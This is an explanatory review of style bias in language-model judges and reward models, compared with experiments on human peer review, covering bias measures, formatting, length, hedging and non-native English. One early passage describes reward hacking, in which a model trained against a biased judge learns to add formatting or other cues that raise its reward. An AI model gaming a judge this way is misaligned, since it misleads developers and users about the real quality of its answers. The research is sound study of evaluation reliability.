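# Style bias in language model judges and what peer review research says about correcting it

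## Model judges, peer review and how a style bias is measured

A model judge is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of text. Developers use model judges to rank chatbots, to supply the reward when training new models, and to pick out promising research ideas. Conference organisers have begun to use them on scientific papers, where they are called model reviewers. The practice spread because human graders are slow and expensive. However, many model judges favour text that is longer, more confident, or formatted with headings and bullet points, even when its substance (the claims, evidence, reasoning and correctness) is no different. A style bias is a systematic change in the verdict that comes from wording, length or layout alone.

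Human peer reviewers have related biases toward polished prose and famous names. Journals and funders have tried for decades to correct these biases, for example by hiding authors' names or splitting the verdict into separate scores. Remedies designed for people may not work on language models. To find out, we need to understand how both kinds of judge reach a verdict and have a way to measure the bias.

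### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt containing instructions, a question or task, and one or more answers. In pointwise scoring, it scores a single answer. A typical prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), sets a scale from 0 to 100, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria, and allows only a whole number as the reply. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and requires written reasoning before the score. Both prompts list clarity as a criterion, so the judge is meant to give the writing some weight. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and returns A, B or, where the prompt permits, a tie. Some prompts add a reference answer, which helps with facts the model may lack, or a rubric, a written list of criteria that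 the judge must apply.

A reward model also scores answers, but without a prompt that lists criteria. Engineers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, so that it learns to give that answer the higher score. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model usually offers no explanation and that its criteria come from its training data. If the people who labelled the pairs preferred long answers, the model's scores can therefore favour long answers too.

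The harm a style bias does depends on how the judge is used. In a benchmark, the judge grades many models' answers to a fixed set of questions, and a bias can rank the wrong model first. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and the model learns to produce whatever raises it, which researchers call reward hacking. If bullet points raise the reward, for example, the model learns to use them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes severe reward hacking in a model trained against a judge that did not reason before its verdict. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained against a reasoning judge earned high marks from a separate "gold-standard" judge, but one more judge's high marks are weak evidence that the answers were better.

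In late 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence ran the first conference-wide trial of model reviewers on live submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in under a day and for less than a dollar a paper. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter to check the mathematics and web search to check the literature. It then criticised and revised its draft. Authors and committee members who answered a voluntary survey rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the widest gap on spotting technical errors. But 49.4% of the reviewers and chairs who answered agreed that the model had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The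 reviews carried no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, so the trial offers little evidence on how much style would affect a model reviewer's scores.

### How peer review works

At a journal, an editor sends a manuscript to outside researchers, reads their reports and decides whether to publish. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is, although the editor knows both. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) replaces "blind" with "anonymized", out of concern that the older word is ableist. It also defines triple anonymized review, which hides the names from the deciding editor as well, and review with all identities visible. Hiding names removes prestige cues, meaning information about who wrote or endorsed a text, but does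 not change the prose.

Computer science publishes much of its work through conferences, and the NeurIPS (2026) *Main Track Handbook* describes the review process at a large one. Review is double-blind, though authors may post a version with their names on it elsewhere, and a reviewer who comes across it by accident may continue reviewing. Each reviewer scores quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5. An area chair, who oversees the paper's reviewers, considers the reports and the authors' reply and makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. The handbook advises area chairs to focus on the comments more than the scores, and warns that a reviewer's stated confidence may be "more a measure of personality".

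The conference's separate reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) ask under quality whether a submission is technically sound and its claims well supported, and under clarity whether it is clearly written and well organised. A reviewer who finds a paper hard to read can therefore record that under clarity without marking down the science. Reviewers may not always keep the two separate, however, because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one attribute raises the scores for unrelated attributes.

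The applicant's record is harder to set aside in grant review, where funders judge plans instead of finished work. The US National Institutes of Health applies its *Simplified Peer Review Framework* to most research project grant applications due since January 2025. Reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They don't score the investigators or their institution, but only mark the expertise and resources as sufficient for the project or explain what is missing. This is meant to keep general scientific reputation from having undue influence.

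NIH reviewers also give an overall impact score, which is a separate judgement rather than an average, so an application can do well overall without being strong in every category. The NeurIPS form also has no formula linking its overall score to the four criteria. Model judges often work the same way. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested rubric prompts in which the model scored five criteria and then gave its verdict in a separate field, without having to use the criterion scores. Style can affect that verdict even if every criterion score is fair.

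### Why different papers cannot reveal a style bias

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, give the definition a compact form. They write a research idea as I = ⟨S, T⟩, where S is its substance and T its presentation. A change of style alone produces I′ = ⟨S, T′⟩. If J is the judge's score and K is whatever background material the judge receives, the effect of the change is

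Δ = J(I′, K) − J(I, K).

For a judge without style bias, Δ stays close to zero.

A style bias is different from a plain mistake. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the example of an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7. A judge might miss the error because it lacks the knowledge or didn't check the arithmetic. But if it rejects the answer in plain text and accepts the same answer in bold type under a confident heading, it has a style bias, and teaching it more arithmetic may not help.

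Comparing the average scores of well-written and badly written papers does not isolate style bias, because the two groups differ in more than their writing. Suppose 70 of 100 polished papers are sound, compared with 40 of 100 rough ones, perhaps because careful researchers also write carefully. A judge that ignores style and gives every sound paper 8 and every unsound paper 4 would give the polished papers an average of 6.8 and the rough ones 5.6. The 1.2-point gap could be mistaken for a reward for polish, even though rewriting any of these papers would not change its score.

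*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the naive comparison from the causal effect for reward models. The naive comparison estimates E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0], the average reward R of texts that have an attribute W minus the average reward of texts that lack it. The causal effect is E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))], where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same text, with and without the attribute, that are otherwise identical. An ordinary collection of papers doesn't contain both versions of each paper, so measuring the causal effect requires creating the missing one.

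Researchers measure style bias with content-preserving rewrites, which are versions of a text meant to change only its style. Ji and colleagues took 600 ideas from published machine-learning papers and had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them to be wordier, grander or more confident, among other variants. Human annotators checked 240 of the pairs and found the substance intact in 92.5% of them. The share was 97.5% for simple paraphrases and 87.5% for the most heavily hyped versions. Because some rewrites changed the substance, especially the most hyped ones, a small measured bias could partly reflect altered content.

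Rewriting models also make changes nobody requested. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it was told to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the intended change with the effect of better spelling. To avoid this, Reber and colleagues rewrite twice. They turn a plain text into a styled one, turn that back into a plain one, and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so its effect cancels. This works only if the unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the style. A rewriter that adds detail when it formats a text and removes detail when it strips the formatting would break the first condition.

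### The bias score

With same-content pairs in hand, a single number can summarise a judge's leaning. Soumik defines a signed bias score:

b = P(prefers the styled version) − P(prefers the plain version).

The score runs from −1, where the judge always picks the plain version, to +1, where it always picks the styled one. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with a formatted and a plain version of the same answer. It picks the formatted version 80 times and the plain version 8 times, and declares 12 ties. Its score is then b = 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

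Ties stay in the denominator because a tie is the right verdict on such a pair. Dropping them would give 72/88, or 0.82, and would give the judge no credit for the 12 pairs it got right. If the pairs are independent, the 95% margin on this result is about ±0.12, so 100 pairs are enough to establish a large bias but too few to distinguish a bias of 0.05 from zero.

The order of the two versions can distort the measured bias. If the formatted version always came first, a judge that always picks the first text would score b = 1 even though formatting had no effect on its choices. Showing every pair in both orders brings that judge's score to zero. Soumik's original set always put the formatted version first, and a later revision added 50 mirrored pairs to remove the problem.

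Averaging b across topics can also hide bias. Because b can be positive or negative, a preference for formatting in mathematics can cancel a preference for plain prose in fiction, as Soumik found with GPT-4o in 2025. A score near zero should therefore be broken down by topic. Ji and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute values of the score shifts. They also measure each shift against a neutral paraphrase, to remove the effect of rewriting itself.

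The score b also does not measure how much substance a judge would give up for style. A judge might score 0.72 by using formatting only to break ties between equal texts, without ever choosing a worse answer over a better one. Zhou and colleagues test for this trade-off directly by starting with pairs in which one answer is better, adding the irrelevant cue to the worse answer, and counting how many previously correct verdicts flip. If a judge was right on 80 pairs and 12 of those verdicts flip, its bias sensitivity rate is 15%.

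### Two requirements on a judge

A judge that gives every text 7 out of 10 has no style bias, but it is useless. In pairwise comparisons it always declares a tie and scores b = 0, and a judge that picks at random also scores about zero. A good judge must ignore changes in style and still detect changes in substance, so identifying one requires testing both.

Ji and colleagues therefore made versions of each idea with altered substance: a "hollow" one without its technical support, a "flawed" one with a gap in its logic, and an "enriched" one with more content. The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the stronger version strictly higher. The adversarial win rate is how often a strong idea in plain words beats a weak one in persuasive language. OpenReviewer, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to write paper reviews, shows why these measures matter. When it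 received background literature from the idea's field, its style shift was only 0.078 points, which alone would suggest very little style bias, but its recognition rate and win rate were both zero. Ji and colleagues interpret this as score collapse, where a judge gives nearly the same score to everything.

Soumik uses a simpler check, cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and seeing whether the judge prefers the complete ones. This guards against a judge that seems free of length bias only because it cannot tell when much of an answer is missing.

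Measuring accuracy on ordinary pairs cannot replace a bias test either. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B that agreed with human preferences 83.1% and 83.0% of the time. After the researchers added irrelevant cues, most of them stylistic, the first model lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the second lost 11.4%.

### When a remedy carries over from people to models

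A remedy from peer review applies to model judges if it relies on a mechanism that exists in models, reduces the bias in experiments with models, and does not lower accuracy.

The condition on mechanism rules out some remedies without an experiment. For example, limiting the number of papers per reviewer is meant to reduce fatigue, but a model that starts each paper with an empty context doesn't get fatigued. Hiding authors' names, which journals and conferences have tested in trials with human reviewers, can improve a model judge's verdicts only if the names affect them.

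If human reviewers and models share a mechanism, that is a reason to expect a correction that works on people to work on models, but it doesn't show that it will. For example, both may show a halo effect, but scoring each criterion separately may reduce it in people and do nothing in a model that writes all its scores in one pass. The only way to find out is to measure the model's bias before and after the correction, using b or a similar measure. The result applies only to the model tested, and a newer one may behave differently.

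The test includes accuracy because a remedy can remove good verdicts along with biased ones. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik found that this lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal. Many benchmarks, however, measure accuracy as agreement with human preferences, so if the humans also liked formatting, a judge that lost its bias would appear to get worse. Using texts with known flaws avoids much of this problem. Biswas and colleagues built their benchmark for the AAAI system by inserting errors into published papers and checking whether the model reviewer found them.

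## How writing quality and length sway human reviewers

Commenting on the writing is part of a peer reviewer's job. In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, Stephen (2021) sorted 1,430 comments on 40 social science papers by subject. Writing accounted for 29.2% of them, nearly as many as method (30.7%) or theory (30.0%). A reviewer can fault the prose and still admire the science. In *Linguistic bias and the hidden costs of science lost in translation*, Reguera (2025), who edits a microbiology journal, quotes one reviewer who called a submission's story "excellent" while asking for better language throughout, and another who called the same submission "basically unreadable".

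Remarks like these don't show whether the prose also lowered the reviewer's opinion of the science. Few researchers have tested this by giving reviewers the same science in better and worse prose.

### Language editing

In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) ran the most thorough of these experiments. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of them native English speakers, and had two professional editors improve each paper. According to the 2023 working paper, one editor reorganised the text and the other polished the sentences, mainly in the title, abstract and introduction. Together they spent about six hours on each paper. The editors had no training in economics, and the students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning.

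Eighteen writing professionals and 30 economists then each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in the edited one. No judge saw both versions of the same paper or knew that some of the papers had been edited.

The writing professionals rated the writing of the edited papers 1.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.60 standard deviations, or SD). The economists rated the overall quality of the edited papers 0.4 points higher (0.20 SD). Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a general economics conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from 59% to about 67%, though the standard error allows a true effect anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. The chance they gave of a good journal publishing the paper rose from 33% to 37%. They also said they would be 5 percentage points less likely to reject it without review if they were the editor, but that estimate is too imprecise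 to rule out no effect.

The economists also scored the writing itself, and the edited papers again gained 0.20 SD, a third of the gain in the writing professionals' scores. This estimate is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If taken at face value, it means that the economists noticed a modest improvement in the writing and scored the edited papers higher overall by the same amount.

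Editing seemed to help badly written papers more, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Feld and colleagues divided the papers into a worse-written and a better-written half, using the writing professionals' ratings of the originals. Editing raised the economists' quality ratings by 0.29 SD in the worse half and 0.12 SD in the better half (p = 0.41 for the difference). It raised the chance of conference acceptance by 11.1 points in the worse half and 5.8 points in the better half (p = 0.35 for the difference).

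The writing professionals' ratings show a much wider gap, 1.04 SD against 0.17, but the way the researchers sorted the papers probably exaggerates it. Only three professionals rated each original, so a paper that happened to get three harsh raters would be put in the worse half and would then appear to improve when other people rated the edited version.

The study's main limitation is reading time. Feld and colleagues asked economists to spend about eight minutes on each paper, but the median economist spent four and a half. They point out that conference committees and journal editors often decide this quickly, sometimes from the abstract or introduction alone. But the result is much weaker evidence of how writing affects a journal reviewer who spends hours on the methods and tables.

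The short reading time also makes it harder to attribute the gain to style alone. The editors followed guidelines to state in the abstract the research question, how the paper answers it and the main findings, and to remove unnecessary hedging. Both versions of the full paper contained the same research, but someone reading for five minutes may have learned more of it from the edited one, which could explain part of the gain.

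The only earlier experiment of this kind that Feld and colleagues found had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong altered the writing in the conclusions of four management papers, and experts tended to rate the clearer versions lower. Feld and colleagues argue that their own result is more trustworthy because they used 30 papers, professional editors and whole texts, and because attitudes to plain language have changed since 1980. Still, Armstrong's result leaves open the possibility that obscure prose sometimes impresses academic readers.

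### Padding

Authors at a 2012 computer vision conference rated longer reviews of their papers as slightly more helpful, but those reviews may actually have been more helpful. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, separated length from content in a randomised trial at the NeurIPS 2022 machine learning conference. The people judging the reviews had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviewing.

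The researchers took ten reviews of ten different papers and lengthened them by hand without adding anything useful. They opened each section by restating its heading, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as prose, and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators received one of the papers and either the short or the long version of its review.

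On a 7-point scale, the short reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. In the same project, authors scored reviews recommending acceptance of their paper 1.4 points above reviews recommending rejection, even when the two were similar in length and other readers thought them about equally good. Padding raised scores by 0.56 points, about 40% of that gap.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared every score for a padded review with every score for its short version, using the statistic

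τ = P(long scores higher) + ½ P(tie).

A τ of 0.5 would mean that length had no effect, and they found 0.64. The signed bias score b, introduced earlier for model judges, equals 2τ − 1 for the same comparisons, so τ = 0.64 corresponds to b = 0.28. That figure isn't directly comparable with b for a model that sees both versions. Here each score came from a different person, and differences in strictness between people pull τ toward 0.5. But a reviewer who saw both versions might have noticed the padding and marked it down.

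The evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, on a 5-point scale, and padding raised all four:

| Criterion | Gain from padding (points) |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Constructive feedback to authors | 0.37 |
| Support for the review's judgements | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

The higher coverage score is the easiest to excuse, since longer text looks more complete. A copied abstract could also pass for a sign of understanding. But the scores for supporting evidence and advice also rose, although the padding added no new evidence for the reviewer's judgements and no new advice. A halo effect would produce this pattern. Asking for a separate score on each criterion did not limit the effect of length to one criterion.

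The setting may have made the evaluators easier to sway. They had volunteered for a study, nothing depended on their scores, and none had reviewed the paper themselves. Someone who knew the paper well might have been quicker to see that the extra text added nothing. The 124 senior evaluators, who had overseen other reviewers, scored padded reviews 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that seniority made evaluators harder to sway.

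### Non-native English

Language editing changes structure, clarity and grammar together. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tried to change the grammar alone. They prepared two versions of each of four real abstracts on speech and language research. One version followed the conventions of international academic English. For the other, one native Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. The researchers then corrected any changes to the science and made sure the English was unconventional but understandable. For example, "development of tone" in one version became "development of the tone" in the other. Scholars in the field rated the scientific quality of each abstract on a five-point scale.

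The abstracts in non-standard English received lower ratings, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The estimated effect in the statistical model was −1.34, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to almost zero, so the true effect could be very large or negligible.

The data were also incomplete, with only 37 people rating all four abstracts and another 16 rating some. Because of a survey error, half the participants saw every abstract in standard English, so only two of the four appeared in both versions. For those two alone, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.21) and appeared in only one of them.

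Politzer-Ahles and colleagues rely most on a different comparison. Two of the four abstracts sometimes appeared in non-standard English. Those two scored worse than the others when they did, but no worse when all four were in standard English (p = 0.033 for the change). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, and they call their results statistically inconclusive. Reguera overstates the study by citing it as having shown that small deviations from standard English made reviewers see the authors as non-native speakers and rate their work lower. The survey did not ask raters whom they imagined as the author.

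Much more evidence exists on who gets published, but most of it is correlational. Reguera describes one exception, a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology*, but it tested the effect of hiding authors' identities, not of changing their prose. *Effect of English proficiency and research funding on acceptance of submitted articles* (Saposnik, Ovbiagele and colleagues, 2014) examined submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*. It considered both language and funding, which are hard to separate because a well-funded group can afford both a language editor and a larger study. *Language and Socioeconomics Predict Geographic Variation in Peer Review Outcomes* (Burns and Fox, 2017) had a similar problem at an ecology journal. Language and socioeconomic conditions together explained much of the difference in outcomes between world regions, but Burns and Fox could not exclude bias against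 the regions themselves. A study led by the ecologist Olivia Smith, which Michigan State University summarises, found lower acceptance rates for authors in countries where English is not the primary language and for those in less developed countries.

Authors' accounts suggest that language affects whether papers are accepted. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023) compared researchers who had each published one paper in English. A journal had rejected work because of the English, according to 38.1% of those from countries with moderate English proficiency and 35.9% of those from countries with low proficiency, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. But authors may not know why their papers were rejected, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper for several reasons may mention the English because it is the easiest flaw to point to.

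In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) randomly gave authors an abstract by a human or by a language model to edit, and told only some of them the source. Reviewers, who did not know the source, accepted both kinds at similar rates. Their decisions correlated with the number of edits, but the authors chose how much to edit, so the correlation may partly reflect which authors edited more, or which abstracts they thought worth the effort.

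### Impressive but irrelevant content

Some experiments add material that sounds scientific but contributes nothing to the argument. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes studies by Weisberg and colleagues in which people found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant facts about the brain. When people had to choose between a good and a bad explanation, they usually chose correctly, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. The irrelevant material could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality, which is more serious than breaking a tie.

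The effect depends on the reader's expertise. In the original research, experts rated bad explanations about the same with and without the irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) found in an online study that adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among less expert readers and lowered them among experts. A specialist reviewing a paper in their own field may be similarly hard to impress. But reviewers often have to judge parts of a paper, such as its statistics, that lie outside their expertise. The replication also gives reason to be cautious about small samples like that of Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, because in its classroom experiment, which used a single test item, a clear preference emerged only after about 400 people had taken part.

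Human readers also sometimes rate bold claims lower than cautious ones. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (2023) compared research abstracts that asserted a cause with versions that reported a statistical relationship and left the cause ambiguous. Participants rated the ambiguous versions 0.34 to 0.53 points higher for quality on a 5-point scale, or 0.48 to 0.80 SD, more than twice the effect of language editing on the economists' ratings. But the change in wording also changed the claim. A reader who thinks a study can't establish a cause has good reason to mark down an abstract that asserts one, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to style alone.

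### Why polish and length might raise scores

One explanation is that clear writing is easier to read. Readers may mistake that ease for a quality of the research, and they may also understand the paper better. Feld and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which undergraduates read abstracts from health science, physics and politics. Better writing improved their understanding and made them more confident that they had understood, so the experiment supports both possibilities.

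The two versions make different predictions about flawed papers. If easy reading creates a misleadingly good impression, editing should raise the score of a flawed paper too. If it improves understanding, editing should sometimes lower that score, because the flaw becomes easier to see. Feld and colleagues did not plant flaws in their papers, so their results don't show which version is right. Neither version explains the padding result well, since the padded reviews used nearly three times as many words to make the same points.

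A second explanation is that readers infer careful research from careful writing. A reviewer usually can't watch the experiment or rerun the analysis, but can see whether someone proofread the text. The writing professionals saw the most improvement in the edited economics papers' spelling and grammar (0.67 SD), so the economists could see signs of care. The same reasoning could explain the padding result if evaluators took length as a sign of effort. Whether such an inference is reasonable depends on how often careful writers are also careful researchers.

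Readers may also make assumptions about who the author is. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* cites a finding by Coates that manuscripts with grammatical errors were more likely to be rejected. It contrasts this with Lindsey and Crusan's finding that the writer's ethnicity seemed to influence assessments and the grammar did not. Unconventional grammar can suggest where an author comes from, even with no name on the paper. The experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues could have helped to separate the effect of such assumptions from that of ease of reading, because they tried to keep both versions equally understandable. But they did not test whether readers understood both equally well.

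A third explanation is limited time. Reguera argues that deadlines and heavy workloads push reviewers toward mental shortcuts, but she relies on general psychology and does not test the claim on reviewers. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. Its 800 participants, who were psychology academics and students, rated a study from its abstract. The study's sample size, 54 or 540 people, affected the ratings, but a statistical error, a p-value that did not match the other reported numbers, made no detectable difference. Readers can see a sample size at a glance, but they need to do a calculation to find the mismatch. The participants may have skipped the calculation to save effort, or they may have noticed the error and thought it minor.

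Lack of time can explain why reviewers rely on what is easy to see, but not why they reward polish when they see it, so it complements the other explanations. A direct test would give some reviewers ten minutes and others several hours with the same edited and unedited papers. If reviewers favor the edited versions because they are taking shortcuts, that advantage should be smaller among those given more time. None of the experiments on writing or padding varied reviewing time in this way.

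Asking reviewers for their reasons is unlikely to reveal what swayed them. Augusteijn and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Atkinson and colleagues sent reviewers a manuscript that was identical except for the statistical significance of its results. Reviewers were three times less likely to reject the version with a significant result. Yet many of those who rejected the manuscript believed they did so because of the study's design, which was the same in every version.

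## How formatting, length and confident wording sway model judges

A person who has read one version of a paper is influenced by it when reading the other, so Feld and Goldberg and their colleagues gave each version to different people. A model judge keeps no memory of the first version, so researchers can give both to the same judge. They can also repeat this with hundreds of texts and change one cue at a time.

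### Formatting

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested five models as judges of answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Each answer came in two forms, plain prose and Markdown, which displays as headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. In the table, a positive b means a preference for the formatted or the longer answer. The last column covers only the 30 formatting pairs that two people also judged.

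| Judge | b for Markdown | b for length | Chose Markdown (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | not tested | not tested | 57% |

The preference for Markdown was strongest on technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted answer to every mathematics question, but in creative writing their preference scores fell to +0.25 and zero, respectively. Headings and lists may make technical answers easier to follow, which would explain this pattern without bias.

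The human annotators provided a check on that explanation. They saw the formatting as a reader would and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to chance. Four of the five models chose Markdown far more often. Llama chose it 73% of the time, which understates its preference because it called most of the other pairs ties and chose plain prose only 3% of the time.

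Two annotators are too few to represent readers in general, and one of them was Soumik. The 57% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, but even at 70%, people would choose Markdown less often than both Gemini models and Claude did. The test also covers only one kind of formatting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers.

These pairs show what a judge does when the content is equal. Zhou and colleagues tested whether formatting can make a judge choose the worse answer. They added attractive formatting to the worse answer and had a model strip it from the better one. Kimi-K2 lost 12.2% of its previously correct verdicts, o4-mini 13.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 22.1% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 41.1%. The largest loss was 61.9%, for Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging.

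Zhou and colleagues wanted to remove pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, so they kept only those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the human preference. But that model had the strongest formatting bias in Soumik's tests, so the filter probably discarded some of the pairs in which formatting was most persuasive. That would make other judges look more robust in these figures than they are.

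Some of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong are noise. Across all twelve cues in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The imbalance was much larger for the weaker judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

### Length and order

Soumik's length test used 50 pairs of answers, one meant to be a padded version of the other. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer answer. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o had almost no preference, but with 50 pairs neither score is clearly different from zero. One passage in the paper still describes a preference for brevity in every model, which contradicts these corrected figures.

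In Soumik's check with shortened answers, all five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o were not simply ignoring length and content. It is weaker evidence about the other three, since a judge that always picked the longer text would also pass.

Zhou and colleagues found large differences between judges when the longer answer was the worse one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.2% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 30.5% and Auto-J-13B 73.8%. A judge that is little affected by one cue may still be swayed by another. For example, o4-mini was among the least affected by formatting, but it lost more than twice as many verdicts to length.

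The preference for length may be weaker when a judge scores one answer at a time. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score answers from 1 to 10 under a detailed rubric. Most gave verbose answers slightly lower scores than the originals. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78. The researchers suggest that the judges penalized unnecessary text because the rubric emphasized correctness and relevance.

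However, the 50 original answers were chosen because GPT-4o had scored them highly, mostly 9 or 10. Padding can't raise a score of 9 out of 10 by much, and answers selected for unusually high scores tend to score lower when scored again. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large length bias than against a small one.

The order in which a judge sees the answers can also sway its verdict, though order has no bearing on quality. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five models, but measured it with two copies of the same text, which a judge can easily see deserve a tie. When Soumik showed about 400 pairs of different answers in both orders and recorded a tie wherever the two verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83. Some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs, but Zhou and colleagues also found that when the better answer moved from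 first to second place, Kimi-K2 lost 25.4% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-8B lost 45.8%. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini lost between 7.9% and 9.6%.

### Confident and hedged papers

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of wording, used 504 whole papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. The confident version had fewer hedges (words that weaken a claim, such as "may" and "appears") and more boosters (words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" and "invariably"). The hedged version had more hedges and fewer boosters. The other two imitated the English of native and non-native speakers, both without grammatical errors.

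Six model reviewers then read one version at a time, without the authors' names, and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings and how often each version in a pair got the higher rating.

| Model reviewer | Original | Native / non-native | Confident | Hedged | Confident higher / hedged higher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% / 8% | 2.7 |
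| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% / 6% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% / 27% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% / 9% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% / 10% | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% / 19% | 2.9 |

All six models favoured the confident version, by ratios of 1.3 to 7.0. The ratios leave out ties, which makes some effects look larger than they are. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same rating for 72% of papers, and its average ratings differed by only 0.14 points.

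Small changes in rating can still change whether a paper is accepted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one, so confident wording raised its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. Its average ratings are close to the threshold, so a one-point change often reverses the decision. Qwen3 VL also rated the hedged versions lower, by 0.31 points on average, but it rated almost everything well above 5 and changed its decision on only 0.2% of papers.

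Changed decisions show a style bias only if more of them go in one direction than the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 11.1% of papers only in the native-like version and 10.9% only in the non-native-like one. Its decision therefore changed for more than a fifth of papers, but with no meaningful preference for either style. Gemini's ratings simply vary a lot when it reviews the same paper again.

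#### A penalty for hedging

The comparison between confident and hedged papers doesn't show whether the models reward confidence or punish caution. The amount of rewording suggests that caution matters more, because the hedged versions differed from the originals far more than the confident ones did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the hedged versions had 13.6.

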